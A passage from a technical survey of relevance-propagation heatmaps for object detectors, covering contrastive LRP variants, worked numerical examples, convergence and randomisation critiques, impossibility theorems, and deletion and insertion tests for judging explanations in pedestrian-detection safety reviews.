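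Tsunakawa and colleagues designed contrastive relevance propagation for SSD. The method starts with a seed of 1 on the target class of one box and applies the positive-weights rule for one layer, down to the features from which SSD computes its class scores. It does the same for the other classes and subtracts their average relevance from the target's. The same rule then carries the differences down to the pixels. The method keeps negative values, so the heatmap has one colour for pixels that favour the target and another for pixels that count against it.

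| Method | Seed on the target | What it subtracts | Where it subtracts | Negative pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLRP, equal weights | S | S / (N − 1) for each other class | Pixels | Set to zero |
| CLRP, negated weights | S | S for the reversed copy of the target | Pixels | Set to zero |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | p(t) · (1 − p(t)) | p(t) · p(n) for each other class | Output layer | Set to zero |
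| Contrastive relevance propagation | 1 | 1 / (N − 1) for each other class | Feature layer | Kept |

Gu et al. and Iwana et al. compared their methods with plain LRP under the positive-weights rule and with several gradient methods. Neither group compared them with a composite, so it is unclear how much a contrast adds to LRP with well-chosen rules.

### Subtracting at the output, a feature layer or the pixels

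The table lists three places of subtraction, but the place makes no difference to the result. Once the detector has processed an image, every fraction zᵢⱼ / zⱼ in the propagation formula is a fixed number. The backward pass only multiplies relevance by these numbers and adds up the products, so it is linear in the seed. For any two seeds s and t and any two numbers a and b:

map(a · s + b · t) = a · map(s) + b · map(t)

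Zhang and colleagues state this for a backward pass that follows only positive weights, and use it to compute the contrast between two maps in one pass. It holds for the basic, epsilon and gamma rules as well, because their fractions also depend only on the forward pass.

Iwana and colleagues used the same property to rewrite the equal-weights form of CLRP as a single seed. Although the papers don't include this result, contrastive relevance propagation for a class score is the equal-weights form of CLRP divided by S, without the clipping at zero, if the two methods use the same rules in the lower layers. The choice is therefore between equal weights and probability weights, with the negated-weights form as a separate option.

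The property also gives programmers a quick test of their code. Subtracting one finished heatmap from the other should give the same result, to within rounding error, as one backward pass from the combined seed. If it doesn't, the code probably clips or rescales relevance during the backward pass, or applies different rules to positive and negative relevance. The test would suit the contrastive mode in Theocharis's YOLOv8 package, for example.

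Iwana and colleagues point out that the seeds of both CLRP and their own method sum to zero. If the propagation rules conserve relevance, the unclipped heatmap sums to zero too. Plain LRP divides the woman's score of 2.3 among the pixels, but the total of an unclipped contrastive heatmap doesn't depend on the score. Clipping makes the total positive, but it still doesn't equal the score.

A zero total also means that positive relevance must balance any negative relevance. Zhang and colleagues note that their contrastive map always has some positive parts unless the two maps are identical. A contrastive heatmap for "pedestrian" would therefore have bright pixels even on an empty road, so those pixels are not evidence that a pedestrian is present.

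### A worked example with three classes

Take a network with two pixels, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3

h₂ = x₁ + 3x₂ = 5

It computes three class scores:

dog = 2h₁ + h₂ = 11

sheep = h₁ + 2h₂ = 13

cat = h₁ + h₂ = 8

Suppose the photograph shows a dog. The network gives "sheep" the highest score, so it has made a mistake.

For "dog", h₁ supplied 6 of the 11 points and h₂ supplied 5. A seed of 1 therefore splits into 0.545 and 0.455. Pixel 1 provided two thirds of h₁ and two fifths of h₂, so it receives 0.545 · 2/3 + 0.455 · 2/5 = 0.545. The other classes work the same way:

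| Class | Score | h₁ | h₂ | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 11 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| Sheep | 13 | 0.231 | 0.769 | 0.462 | 0.538 |
| Cat | 8 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Dog minus the mean of sheep and cat | | +0.243 | −0.243 | +0.065 | −0.065 |

The plain heatmaps for the classes are nearly alike, although the relevance of the hidden neurons differs clearly between the classes. Both hidden neurons take input from both pixels, so most of the difference cancels when LRP propagates relevance back to the pixels.

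The last row is the same whether one subtracts the finished heatmaps, subtracts at the hidden layer and continues from there, or starts with a seed of 1 for dog and −0.5 each for sheep and cat. Clipping negative values to zero breaks this equality. If the code clips at the pixels, their values become 0.065 and 0. If it clips at the hidden layer, only the 0.243 on h₁ continues downward, so the pixels receive 0.162 and 0.081, and pixel 2 appears to support "dog" when it had counted against it.

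Softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.118 for dog, 0.876 for sheep and 0.006 for cat. With the target's seed scaled to 1, sheep gets a weight of −0.993 and cat −0.007. The heatmap becomes +0.084 and −0.084, which is almost exactly dog minus sheep. This comparison is more useful for this mistake because there is no need to explain why the network did not answer "cat".

#### Small differences in full colour

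Values of +0.065 and −0.065 are small next to plain values of about 0.5, but software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, as Iwana and colleagues and Tsunakawa and colleagues both did. Dividing by the largest value turns the pixels into +1 and −1, which might appear as the strongest red and the strongest blue, and a difference of 0.0001 would look the same after rescaling.

A strongly coloured contrastive heatmap can therefore come from two plain heatmaps that are almost identical. Rounding or small changes in the propagation rules might then alter it considerably. An engineer can guard against this by reporting the size of the difference alongside the contrastive heatmap. Here the absolute differences add up to 0.13, against a total of 1 for the plain heatmap. This figure takes one line of code to compute, though none of the three papers proposes it.

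#### Shares and amounts

Setting each pixel to zero in turn checks the example directly. Without pixel 2, "dog" and "sheep" both score 6, so "sheep" no longer leads. Without pixel 1, "dog" scores 5 and "sheep" scores 7, so "sheep" still leads by 2 points. Pixel 2 therefore accounts for the whole mistake, and pixel 1 adds 6 points to each class.

The contrastive heatmap is right about pixel 2, but it gives pixel 1 a value of +0.084, as if that pixel favoured "dog" over "sheep". Pixel 1 contributes 6 points to each class. The seeds give both classes the same total, so the subtraction compares the pixel's share of each class, and 6 points out of 11 is a larger share than 6 out of 13.

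Seeding dog with its score, 11, and sheep with the negative of its score, −13, gives 0 for pixel 1 and −2 for pixel 2. These values match the covering test and add up to the difference between the scores. The match is exact only because the example has no biases or activation functions. In a real detector, this seed brings back the problem that negative raw scores reverse the signs under the positive-weights rule. None of the three methods uses this seed, though it seems worth trying where both scores are positive.

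#### Evidence that the classes share

In the same example, removing pixel 1 lowers the dog score from 11 to 5. Yet the comparison by amounts gives that pixel zero, because it contributes equally to the "sheep" score. A contrast removes whatever the classes have in common, including evidence that the target's score depends on, which is a risk for safety work.

Suppose the stripes of the zebra crossing raise both the woman's pedestrian score and the bicycle score for the same box. Subtracting "bicycle" then makes the stripes darker or removes them, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the detector ignores the road. Iwana and colleagues show a heatmap for "spider web" from which the spider has almost vanished, and they count this as a success. It is a success if the aim is to find the web, but a classifier may well have learned that a spider makes a web more likely, and in that case the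 method has removed a real influence on the score.

The plain heatmap is the better starting point for checking whether a detector relies on context. The contrastive heatmap suits wrong-class errors, because evidence shared by both classes does not explain why the detector predicted one instead of the other.

### Explaining where the box went

SSD's position values need a different treatment because they have no rival classes and can be negative as well as positive. Tsunakawa and colleagues proceed as follows:

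1. Place a seed of 1 on one position value.
2. If the value is positive, divide the relevance among positive contributions only. If it is negative, divide it among negative contributions only.
3. At the feature layer, subtract the average relevance that the classes assign to each neuron.
4. Carry the result down to the pixels with the positive-weights rule.

The rule switch in step 2 makes relevance indicate a push in the direction the box moved, whether left or right. The subtraction in step 3 removes neurons that would have received relevance for almost any class. These steps were meant to give relevance the same meaning in explanations of class and of position.

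The fixed seed of 1 also ensures that there is something to pass back when the shift is zero, but it makes the heatmap sensitive to the sign of a shift close to zero. Suppose the woman's bag contributes +5 to the horizontal value and her left arm contributes −4.9. The total is +0.1, and in step 2 the whole seed goes to the bag. If the arm contributed −5.1, the total would be −0.1 and the whole seed would go to the arm. The box would barely move, but the heatmap could look completely different. When a value is close to zero, it would be sensible to compute heatmaps for both directions.

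After step 3, negative relevance in these heatmaps marks features that mattered less for the position than they do for an average class. It does not mean that those features pushed the box the other way, because step 2 has already left out the opposing contributions. Interpreting a heatmap also requires knowing where the default box started. If it started well to the left of the woman, a large shift to the right is correct, and a heatmap of that shift does not explain an error.

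*ODAM* handles direction by separating positive from negative gradients. Positive gradients highlight features that expand the box, mostly at the object's extremities, and negative gradients highlight features that shrink it, which lie further inside. In a user study of four versions, people found the positive-gradient version the most useful for understanding how the detector placed the box.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that such explanations are incomplete unless they state what the output is being compared with. They reject *ODAM*'s sign convention for box edges as misguided intuition. Their baseline is a completely black image. The detection transformer DETR still returns boxes and class scores for it, and they explain how the output for the real image differs from these. They would judge a heatmap by how closely its values add up to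 that difference. A balanced contrastive heatmap can't meet this standard in general, because its values add up to zero whatever the difference is. Their paper is a preprint, and a black image is a debatable baseline for a detector that often works at night. But they are right that a position heatmap needs a stated reference, and for SSD that is the default box.

### Two errors examined in SSD

Tsunakawa and colleagues tried their method on errors that an existing SSD model made on photographs from Pascal VOC 2012. They did not retrain the model.

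In one photograph, SSD labelled a dog as a sheep. Heatmaps were computed for "dog" and "sheep", and every value in the sheep heatmap below the 85th percentile was masked. This leaves the 15% of values that most favour "sheep", where an engineer would look for the cause of the error. However, a percentile threshold keeps the same number of pixels whether the evidence for "sheep" is strong or weak, so the masked heatmap cannot show how strong it was. Covering those pixels in the photograph and running SSD again would show whether the label depended on them.

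The other error was a box that SSD had made worse during adjustment by moving it left and up and making it wider and taller. Four heatmaps, one for each position value, appear next to pictures of the box before and after the adjustment. Using separate heatmaps is sensible because the shift and the widening may have different causes.

These two examples show that the method can produce separate heatmaps for a class error and for each part of a position error, but they don't show how often those heatmaps lead to the real cause. The survey by Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad credits the method with more precise and trustworthy heatmaps, but two examples are not enough to support "trustworthy".

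### Choosing what to compare with

Gu et al. and Iwana et al. developed their methods for classifiers that choose one of many classes. Detectors differ from these classifiers in several ways that affect the choice of contrast. The papers do not cover these differences, so most of what follows is inference from their formulas.

In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, a contrast improves a classifier's heatmap for one animal mainly by removing the other. A detector has already separated the two into different boxes. The seed for the zebra's box contrasts "zebra" only with the other class scores of that box, so the contrast is between classes for the same pixels, which is a finer distinction. Gu and colleagues concede that their heatmaps for similar classes still look similar. The success of contrastive methods on photographs with several objects may therefore be weak evidence of how well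 they can separate "pedestrian" from "cyclist" within one box.

Equal weights are a poor choice for separating "pedestrian" from "cyclist". The COCO benchmark has 80 classes, so each class other than the target gets about 1.3% of the subtraction, and most, such as giraffes and sofas, have little in common with people. If a detector had 80 such classes including "pedestrian" and "cyclist", both heatmaps would probably highlight the person, because subtracting mostly unrelated classes cancels few of the features that identify a person. A seed of +1 on "pedestrian" and −1 on "cyclist" compares the two classes directly and should make the bicycle stand out. The same seed would suit the woman labelled "bicycle".

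#### Independent class scores

Many detectors, including YOLOv3 and RetinaNet, compute each class score independently instead of using softmax, so a box can score 0.91 for "pedestrian" and 0.30 for "bicycle". The gradient of the pedestrian score with respect to the raw bicycle score is then zero. Following Iwana and colleagues' idea exactly would therefore place a seed on "pedestrian" alone, as plain LRP does.

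Using their formula anyway produces positive and negative seeds that don't cancel. For example, scores of 0.91, 0.30 and 0.02 for "pedestrian" (the target), "bicycle" and "van" give seeds of 0.082, −0.273 and −0.018, which add up to −0.209. Together, the negative seeds are more than three times as large in magnitude as the target's seed, so clipping may leave little of the heatmap even though the detector was confident.

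Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, applied the formula to YOLOv3 and extended it to cover several boxes in one heatmap. Their pictures for a television, a chair and a bottle show that it can produce readable results. But their extension penalises every non-target output by the average score of all the target boxes, so a confident box for the van would affect how much the method subtracts at the woman's box. A seed on one box is safer for examining one detection. Equal weights and a chosen pair of classes both stay balanced with independent scores.

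#### Detectors with one class

A detector that detects only pedestrians has no other class to subtract, and the equal-weights formula would divide by zero. If the detector has a softmax over "pedestrian" and "background", the contrast is one minus the other. Equal weights and probability weights then give heatmaps that differ only in scale.

If the detector has a single independent pedestrian score, only the negated-weights form is available. It compares features that raise the score with features that lower it, which is a reasonable comparison for a missed pedestrian, but it gives the two sides equal totals. Contributions that the basic rule would show as 6 and −2 become 4 and −4, so the heatmap does not show that the evidence in favour was three times as strong. The negated-weights form also has nothing to subtract when no feature lowers the score. In the three-class example every weight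 is positive, so the reversed copy passes nothing on and the result is the plain heatmap.

#### Background as the contrast

SSD and Faster R-CNN reserve one output for background. Most of the misses that Miller and colleagues traced were well-placed boxes scored as background, so the useful comparison for a missed pedestrian is between "pedestrian" and "background".

With equal weights, background gets only 5% of the subtraction when there are the 20 object classes of Pascal VOC and one background class. Probability weights account for background much better. Suppose the woman's box has a probability of 0.12 for "pedestrian", 0.85 for "background" and 0.03 for everything else. Background then gets 0.85 / 0.88, or 97% of the subtraction, without the engineer having to choose that weight.

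The same is often true of correct detections. If the woman's box has 0.91 for "pedestrian" and 0.08 for "background", background accounts for 89% of the subtraction. The heatmap then mostly shows why the detector found something there, and only slightly why it found a pedestrian instead of a cyclist. The caption "contrastive heatmap for pedestrian" would hide this, so the caption should list the subtracted classes and their weights.

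Background is also an unusual class to subtract because it covers road, sky, walls and everything else without a label, so it may have few features of its own. Part of its score may come from the bias, which cannot be attributed to any pixel. A detector with independent scores has no background output, and a box counts as background only because every class score is low. An engineer who wants to know why such a detector missed the woman can use the negated-weights form, or plain LRP with the basic rule in the last layer.

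The engineer chooses the contrast, and this can cause trouble in a safety review. With 80 classes, a detected person has 79 pairwise heatmaps, and some will probably be bright on the person's body whatever the detector relies on. Fixing the contrast before looking at any heatmap, and using the same one for every detection of the same kind, would prevent the engineer from picking the most reassuring heatmap.

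## Mathematical results and randomisation tests

Fixing the contrast in advance is worthwhile only if the heatmap depends on what the detector learned. A heatmap might outline the woman on the crossing only because the photograph has strong edges there. It would then look much the same for "pedestrian", "van", or a network with random weights. Researchers have studied this problem with proofs and experiments that deliberately damage a network. The work described here concerns image classifiers and simpler models, so applying it to detectors takes some inference.

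### The rank-one argument

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why the positive-weights rule gives every class nearly the same heatmap. For a given image, each step of the backward pass multiplies the relevance values by a matrix of fractions. Each column lists the shares of one neuron's relevance that go to the neurons in the layer below. The whole backward pass is the product of these matrices, which have no negative entries under the positive-weights rule.

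A long product of non-negative matrices tends towards rank one, meaning all its columns become multiples of a single column. Each step down the network takes weighted averages of the columns, and repeated averaging makes their directions more similar. Once they all point in the same direction, every seed produces the same pattern at the pixels. The class can then change only the pattern's overall size or sign, and software removes differences in size when it rescales the heatmap.

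The dog-and-sheep network from the previous section shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose it had further layers of two neurons that divided relevance in the same proportions as its hidden neurons do:

| Layers below the hidden neurons | First neuron's share for "dog" | First neuron's share for "sheep" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5455 | 0.2308 | 0.3147 |
| 1 | 0.5455 | 0.4615 | 0.0839 |
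| 2 | 0.5455 | 0.5231 | 0.0224 |
| 3 | 0.5455 | 0.5395 | 0.0060 |
| 5 | 0.5455 | 0.5450 | 0.0004 |

Every layer reduces the difference to 4/15 of what it was.

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit in which no column is all zeros and every two columns share at least one input. Fully connected layers satisfy these conditions, but convolutions do so only in part because neurons at distant places in the image share no inputs. In convolutional layers, the patterns converge first at each location and more slowly across the whole image.

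Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated a chain of random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of the classifier VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical to within rounding error. The simulation treated each convolution as covering a single location, so it shows convergence only at one location, not across an image.

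They also tested three trained networks on 200 images: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for small photographs. They passed different sets of random relevance values down from the final layer and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two patterns differ only in scale. Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity under the positive-weights rule was above 0.999999.

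Another test compared the heatmap for an image's correct class with one for a class picked at random. The measure was structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. Methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The results for LRP depended on the rules:

| Rules | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule everywhere | No convergence | No convergence |
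| Positive-weights rule everywhere | Fast convergence | Convergence |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2 and β = −1 | Convergence | Convergence |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 5 and β = −4 | Weaker convergence, noisy heatmaps | Considerable convergence |
| Composite: basic rule in the fully connected layers, alpha-beta rule in the convolutions | Convergence in the convolutions only | Convergence across the image |

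The gamma rule lies between the basic and positive-weights rules, so one would expect more convergence as γ grows.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the problem partly because the usual test photographs each show one object. A heatmap that highlights the only object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain. The same can happen with a detector when an engineer examines one box around one person.

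### What remains for a contrastive heatmap

The seeds of a balanced contrast add up to zero, and this has an awkward consequence when the backward pass converges. Start "pedestrian" and "bicycle" with a seed of 1 each, and let c be the pattern that all classes share. Each heatmap is c plus a small remainder e that belongs to the class:

map(pedestrian) = c + e(pedestrian)

map(bicycle) = c + e(bicycle)

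map(pedestrian) − map(bicycle) = e(pedestrian) − e(bicycle)

The shared pattern cancels, so the contrastive heatmap contains only the remainders. After five layers in the table above, these are +0.0004 and −0.0004, which rescaling would still show in full colour. The remainders come from the class weights, so they are not necessarily noise, but with enough layers they shrink towards the size of the rounding error.

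Sixt and colleagues found that the result of contrastive LRP resembled the plain difference between two heatmaps of one photograph, one for "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". After rescaling both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, they report the size of the difference as 0.000371. They conclude that subtraction does not solve the convergence problem. They say the same of Zhang and colleagues' contrastive method, which makes heatmaps more sensitive to the class but would lose that sensitivity if the network had more fully connected layers.

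This seems to conflict with the heatmaps in which contrastive LRP separated a zebra from an elephant. The likely explanation is that convolutions converge separately at each location, so the fine detail there is the same for every class. The class still affects the relative brightness of different locations, so a contrast can brighten the zebra's part of the photograph and darken the elephant's. Sixt and colleagues observed much the same with the composite on VGG-16, where changing the upper layers rescaled parts of the heatmap without altering its details.

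There is less to rescale in a detector, because the pedestrian and bicycle scores of one box usually come from the same small patch of a feature map, so both backward passes start from nearly the same place. If the layers below use the positive-weights rule, as they do in contrastive relevance propagation, the details that distinguish the woman from a bicycle are the most likely to vanish. This is an inference from the theorem and should be tested on a detector.

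Sixt and colleagues favour preserving negative relevance through every layer. Of the methods they tested that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT avoided convergence. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those on a reference image, and allows positive and negative relevance to interact during the backward pass. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This is a reason to combine a contrast with an LRP composite that preserves negative contributions well below the output layer, even if this adds some noise.

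### Active neurons and the deep Taylor derivation

A year earlier, Gu and colleagues had instead blamed the pattern of active neurons. Inactive neurons receive no relevance, and a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, passes relevance back only to the neuron that supplied that value. The image alone determines which neurons are active and which supply the largest values, so in their view it also determines the pattern in the heatmap.

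Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, although they describe it as blaming "missing ReLU masks and Pooling switches", which is not quite what Gu and colleagues wrote. The basic rule is a better test of the disagreement because it uses the same active neurons and pooling winners as the positive-weights rule but does not converge, so active neurons can't be the whole cause.

In both accounts, the image determines which routes relevance can take, and the class enters only at the top. Gu and colleagues explain which neurons can receive relevance. The rank-one argument also explains why the amounts become equal, and so it predicts which rules will fail. It implies that subtraction, which Gu and colleagues present as the solution, corrects the effect without removing its cause.

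They also criticise deep Taylor decomposition, the usual mathematical justification for LRP. The decomposition treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the neuron's inputs and approximates that function near a point where the neuron's output is zero. The first-order terms become the shares, and different choices of point lead to different propagation rules. Gu and colleagues show that the higher-order terms would not change the rules, so the approximation itself is not the problem.

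They object to an assumption made before the approximation, that each neuron's relevance equals its output. This holds in the last layer, where the seed is the score, but generally fails in lower layers. In the dog-and-sheep network, the first hidden neuron outputs 3, but its relevance is 6 when "dog" starts with its full score of 11, and 3 when "sheep" starts with 13. If relevance equalled output in every layer, it could not depend on the class.

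The derivation would hold under the weaker assumption that a neuron's relevance is proportional to its output, with a factor that stays constant for small changes to the image. But that factor depends on every layer above, so one would have to show that it is stable in the network being explained. The dispute seems unsettled. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) still describes LRP and similar methods as lacking a solid theoretical foundation.

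### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple experiment in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). It runs as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers.
3. Compute the heatmap again and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down and repeat, until the whole network is random.

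Randomising the last layer of a trained network leaves it unable to classify anything. If its heatmaps hardly change, they can't have depended much on what that layer had learned. Adebayo and colleagues reported this failure for guided backpropagation, a method that passes back only positive gradients.

Sixt and colleagues extended the test to LRP. Under the positive-weights rule, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after they randomised both fully connected and convolutional layers of VGG-16. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole heatmap, so they also compared the inverted version and used the higher score. The basic rule passed the test, while the composite heatmaps changed on VGG-16 but mostly through the coarse rescaling described above.

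Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test is a poor way to rank methods. Binder and several co-authors helped invent LRP, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their arguments can be checked. They first showed that, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods in the randomisation test but clearly better in a test that blurred the highlighted regions and measured the drop in the score.

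This is partly because noisy heatmaps score well in the randomisation test. SSIM includes a factor that measures how closely two pictures vary together, and this factor is close to its minimum for two unrelated noise patterns. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the average squared difference. With their scaling, unrelated noise that averages zero gives a squared difference of 2, and the gradient methods came close to 2. The basic rule also produces speckled heatmaps, so some of its success in the test may come from noise.

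Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to part of an image, such as the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on that part, whatever the layers above do, and a faithful heatmap should stay dark there. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above layer 12 and applied a composite with the gamma rule, the heatmaps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish.

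They prove that strongly active neurons will probably continue to contribute most. For example, a neuron might have a strong and a weak group of inputs, equal in number, with every strong input at least ten times as large as any weak one. If the weights are random, their formula gives at most about a 3% chance that the weak group's contribution exceeds a positive contribution from the strong group. This limit rises to about 6% if the weak group has four times as many inputs.

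Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores before and after were still strongly correlated because most of the signal bypassed that layer. A heatmap that changed completely would therefore have misrepresented the randomised network. Detectors with skip connections should show the same effect.

Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test but recommend using it only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a heatmap. They also list earlier criticisms. The original test discarded the sign of each pixel's value, and the gradient method Integrated Gradients passes once the sign is kept. Other researchers found that the same method can pass or fail depending on the task.

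These objections do not answer the evidence against the positive-weights rule, because Sixt and colleagues got nearly identical heatmaps for different classes in a trained network, without randomising any weights. Noise could only have made those heatmaps less alike. A reviewer can run the same check on a detector by moving the seed on the woman's box from "pedestrian" to "van" and measuring how much the heatmap changes. If the two heatmaps match almost perfectly, the explanation clearly fails the check, but a large change does not prove that it is faithful.

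Even if Binder and colleagues are right that the fish and the hats belong in the heatmap, a heatmap that outlines a pedestrian is weak evidence that a detector has learned to recognise pedestrians. The network with random upper layers could no longer recognise a fish, yet its heatmap still showed a recognisable one.

#### A rival account from 2025

Zheng and colleagues offer one explanation for all of these results. They prove that in a network with one large hidden layer and suitably random weights, methods that filter out negative terms produce a heatmap resembling the input image. Adding layers tends to strengthen the resemblance. In trained networks the resemblance is weaker, because the upper layers no longer respond to some of the image's content. For example, their VGG-16 heatmaps of a bird kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches behind it. They conclude that such heatmaps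 show which parts of the image the network still carries forward, not how important each pixel is.

They tested this account against the earlier ones. They read the rank-one argument as implying that no change to the upper layers can alter the heatmap. But when they deleted most of the weights in those layers, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, much of the heatmap's content disappeared. This is weaker evidence against Sixt and colleagues than it appears, because matrices with so many zeros may converge far more slowly or fall outside the theorem's conditions.

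Zheng and colleagues tested Binder's account by starting the backward pass once from the strongest 10% of a layer's activations and once from the weakest 10% of those above zero. The two heatmaps differed when the pass started from lower layers but were the same when it started from higher ones. They conclude that large activations are not the deciding factor. The rank-one argument predicts this result for the positive-weights rule, since any starting pattern should lead to the same heatmap after enough layers. Zheng and colleagues' account has the advantage of also covering guided backpropagation, which doesn't use non-negative matrices.

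By 2026 the criticism had become part of general guidance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that assign values to inputs, lists failing randomisation tests as a common result of modifying the backward-pass rules.

### Impossibility theorems

An engineer who sees a bright patch on the zebra stripes will want to know whether the pedestrian score would change without them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many methods cannot answer such questions reliably. Their theorem covers any method with these properties:

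- **Completeness:** the values of all inputs add up to the output for this image minus the average output for a baseline, such as a black image.
- **Linearity:** if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the value that its own function would give it.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two widely used methods, have both. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question, and that the set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this last condition.

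Suppose a user uses an input's value to decide whether the output is sensitive to that input. In the worst case over all the networks the user might face, the theorem limits the chance of correctly recognising an insensitive network to at most 1 minus the chance of correctly recognising a sensitive one. Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with a chance of 0.5 for each.

The proof works because completeness makes an input's attribution depend on the baseline, which may be far from the image. For any behaviour near the image and any attribution for the input, one can construct a network that has both by adjusting its behaviour further away. Two networks can therefore give an input the same attribution but respond to it in opposite ways.

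Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks per dataset and examined 20 examples with each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing, and on images simple gradients did no better. However, the image test changed single pixels, which seldom affect any network's output. It is therefore weaker evidence about a region as large as a zebra crossing, although the theorem extends to groups of inputs.

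#### Whether the theorem covers LRP

None of the standard LRP rules exactly meets the definition of completeness, which requires the values to add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. LRP has no baseline, and with the score as the seed, its values add up to the whole score. That equals the required difference only if the output for the baseline is zero. An all-zero image meets this condition in a ReLU network without biases. But doubling every pixel value in such a network doubles the output, so these networks are too restricted for the theorem's richness assumption.

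Biases can make LRP's relevance totals violate completeness. A neuron that computes max(0, x + 1) outputs 3 for x = 2 and 1 for x = 0, so completeness relative to x = 0 requires a total relevance of 2. The basic rule assigns the input a relevance of 3 if it leaves the bias out of the division. Counting the bias as another input corrects this case, but for max(0, x − 1) at x = 2 it assigns the input 2 where completeness requires 1. The epsilon rule also loses relevance, and the relevance in a balanced contrast always sums to zero. LRP can give different heatmaps for two implementations of the same function, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues define a method as depending only on the function.

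The theorem therefore doesn't apply to LRP directly, but a small example shows the same weakness. Let one input stand for the woman's legs and another for the stripes, each with a value of 1. Network A adds them and scores 2. Network B adds them, doubles the sum and caps the result at 2, which two ReLU neurons can do, so it also scores 2. Each network treats the two inputs identically, so any LRP rule that conserves relevance and gives none to biases must assign 1 to each input in both networks.

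Setting the stripes to zero lowers network A's score to 1 and leaves network B's at 2. The heatmaps are identical, but the correct answers to the engineer's question are opposite. The engineer can get the answer by editing the stripes out of the photograph and running the detector again. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model repeatedly.

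*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, with a proof checked in the proof-checking software Lean. Its examples are decision trees and regression models, so the result applies to detectors only by analogy. If nearly all the pedestrians in the training photographs are on crossings, one detector may rely on the person and an equally accurate one on the stripes. A ranking that was the same for both would be wrong about at least one. An engineer can avoid the problem by explaining one fixed detector, but then has to compute new heatmaps after every retraining.

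### Heatmaps that change while the output does not

People can also alter heatmaps on purpose. Sixt and colleagues cite two demonstrations with other methods. Viering and colleagues (2019) arbitrarily changed the heatmaps of Grad-CAM, a gradient method, by slightly altering the network's architecture. Slack and colleagues (2020) built a classifier whose bias could be hidden from SHAP and LIME, which probe a model with altered inputs.

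Because LRP depends on how a network is implemented, someone could also alter the explanation by changing the implementation, for example by merging batch normalisation layers. An accuracy test would not reveal the alteration.

This limits what a buyer can conclude from a supplier's heatmaps. Even an honest team that tries several sets of rules and keeps the clearest heatmaps could easily settle on the positive-weights rule, whose smooth outlines would look the same for almost any class. A buyer who receives only heatmaps cannot test for this or confirm which network produced them. A reviewer with access to the network can choose the rules independently, change the class in the seed, and cover the highlighted regions to see whether the score falls. The reviewer should also confirm that the network is the version installed in the vehicle.

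## Tests that cover up or locate what the map highlights

A reviewer can test one bright region of a heatmap by covering it and running the detector again. The deletion test extends this to the whole heatmap and reduces the result to one number, which researchers can average over thousands of detections. The pointing game checks only whether the brightest pixel lies on the object.

### Deletion and insertion

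To test a heatmap of the woman's pedestrian score by deletion, an engineer would:

1. Rank all pixels from the highest heatmap value to the lowest.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a filler, such as black, grey or random colours.
3. Run the detector on the altered photograph and record the score.
4. Replace the next few per cent, and continue until nothing of the photograph is left.
5. Plot the score against the share of pixels replaced and compute the area under the curve.

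A smaller area is better because it means the heatmap ranks the important pixels higher. Suppose the engineer replaces a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one heatmap, the score falls from 0.91 to 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, which gives an area of 0.25. With another, it falls from 0.91 to 0.85, 0.70, 0.30 and 0, which gives an area of 0.58.

Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area under the score curve is good. Insertion and deletion can give different results. If the detector can recognise the woman from either her head or her legs, restoring her head raises the score at once, but deleting only her head changes little. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) describes insertion as a search for the least information sufficient for a detection. Deletion finds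 a larger set of pixels, whose removal makes the detection fail.

Neither test checks negative relevance well. Pixels that count against "pedestrian" come last in the ranking, so the engineer deletes them when the score is already close to zero. Deleting them first and checking whether the score rises would test negative relevance properly.

### Tracking a box that moves or disappears

A classifier returns a score for "zebra" no matter how much of the image is covered, but a detector may return no box for a covered person, or a box that has shifted to someone nearby. The engineer therefore has to decide which box's score to record.

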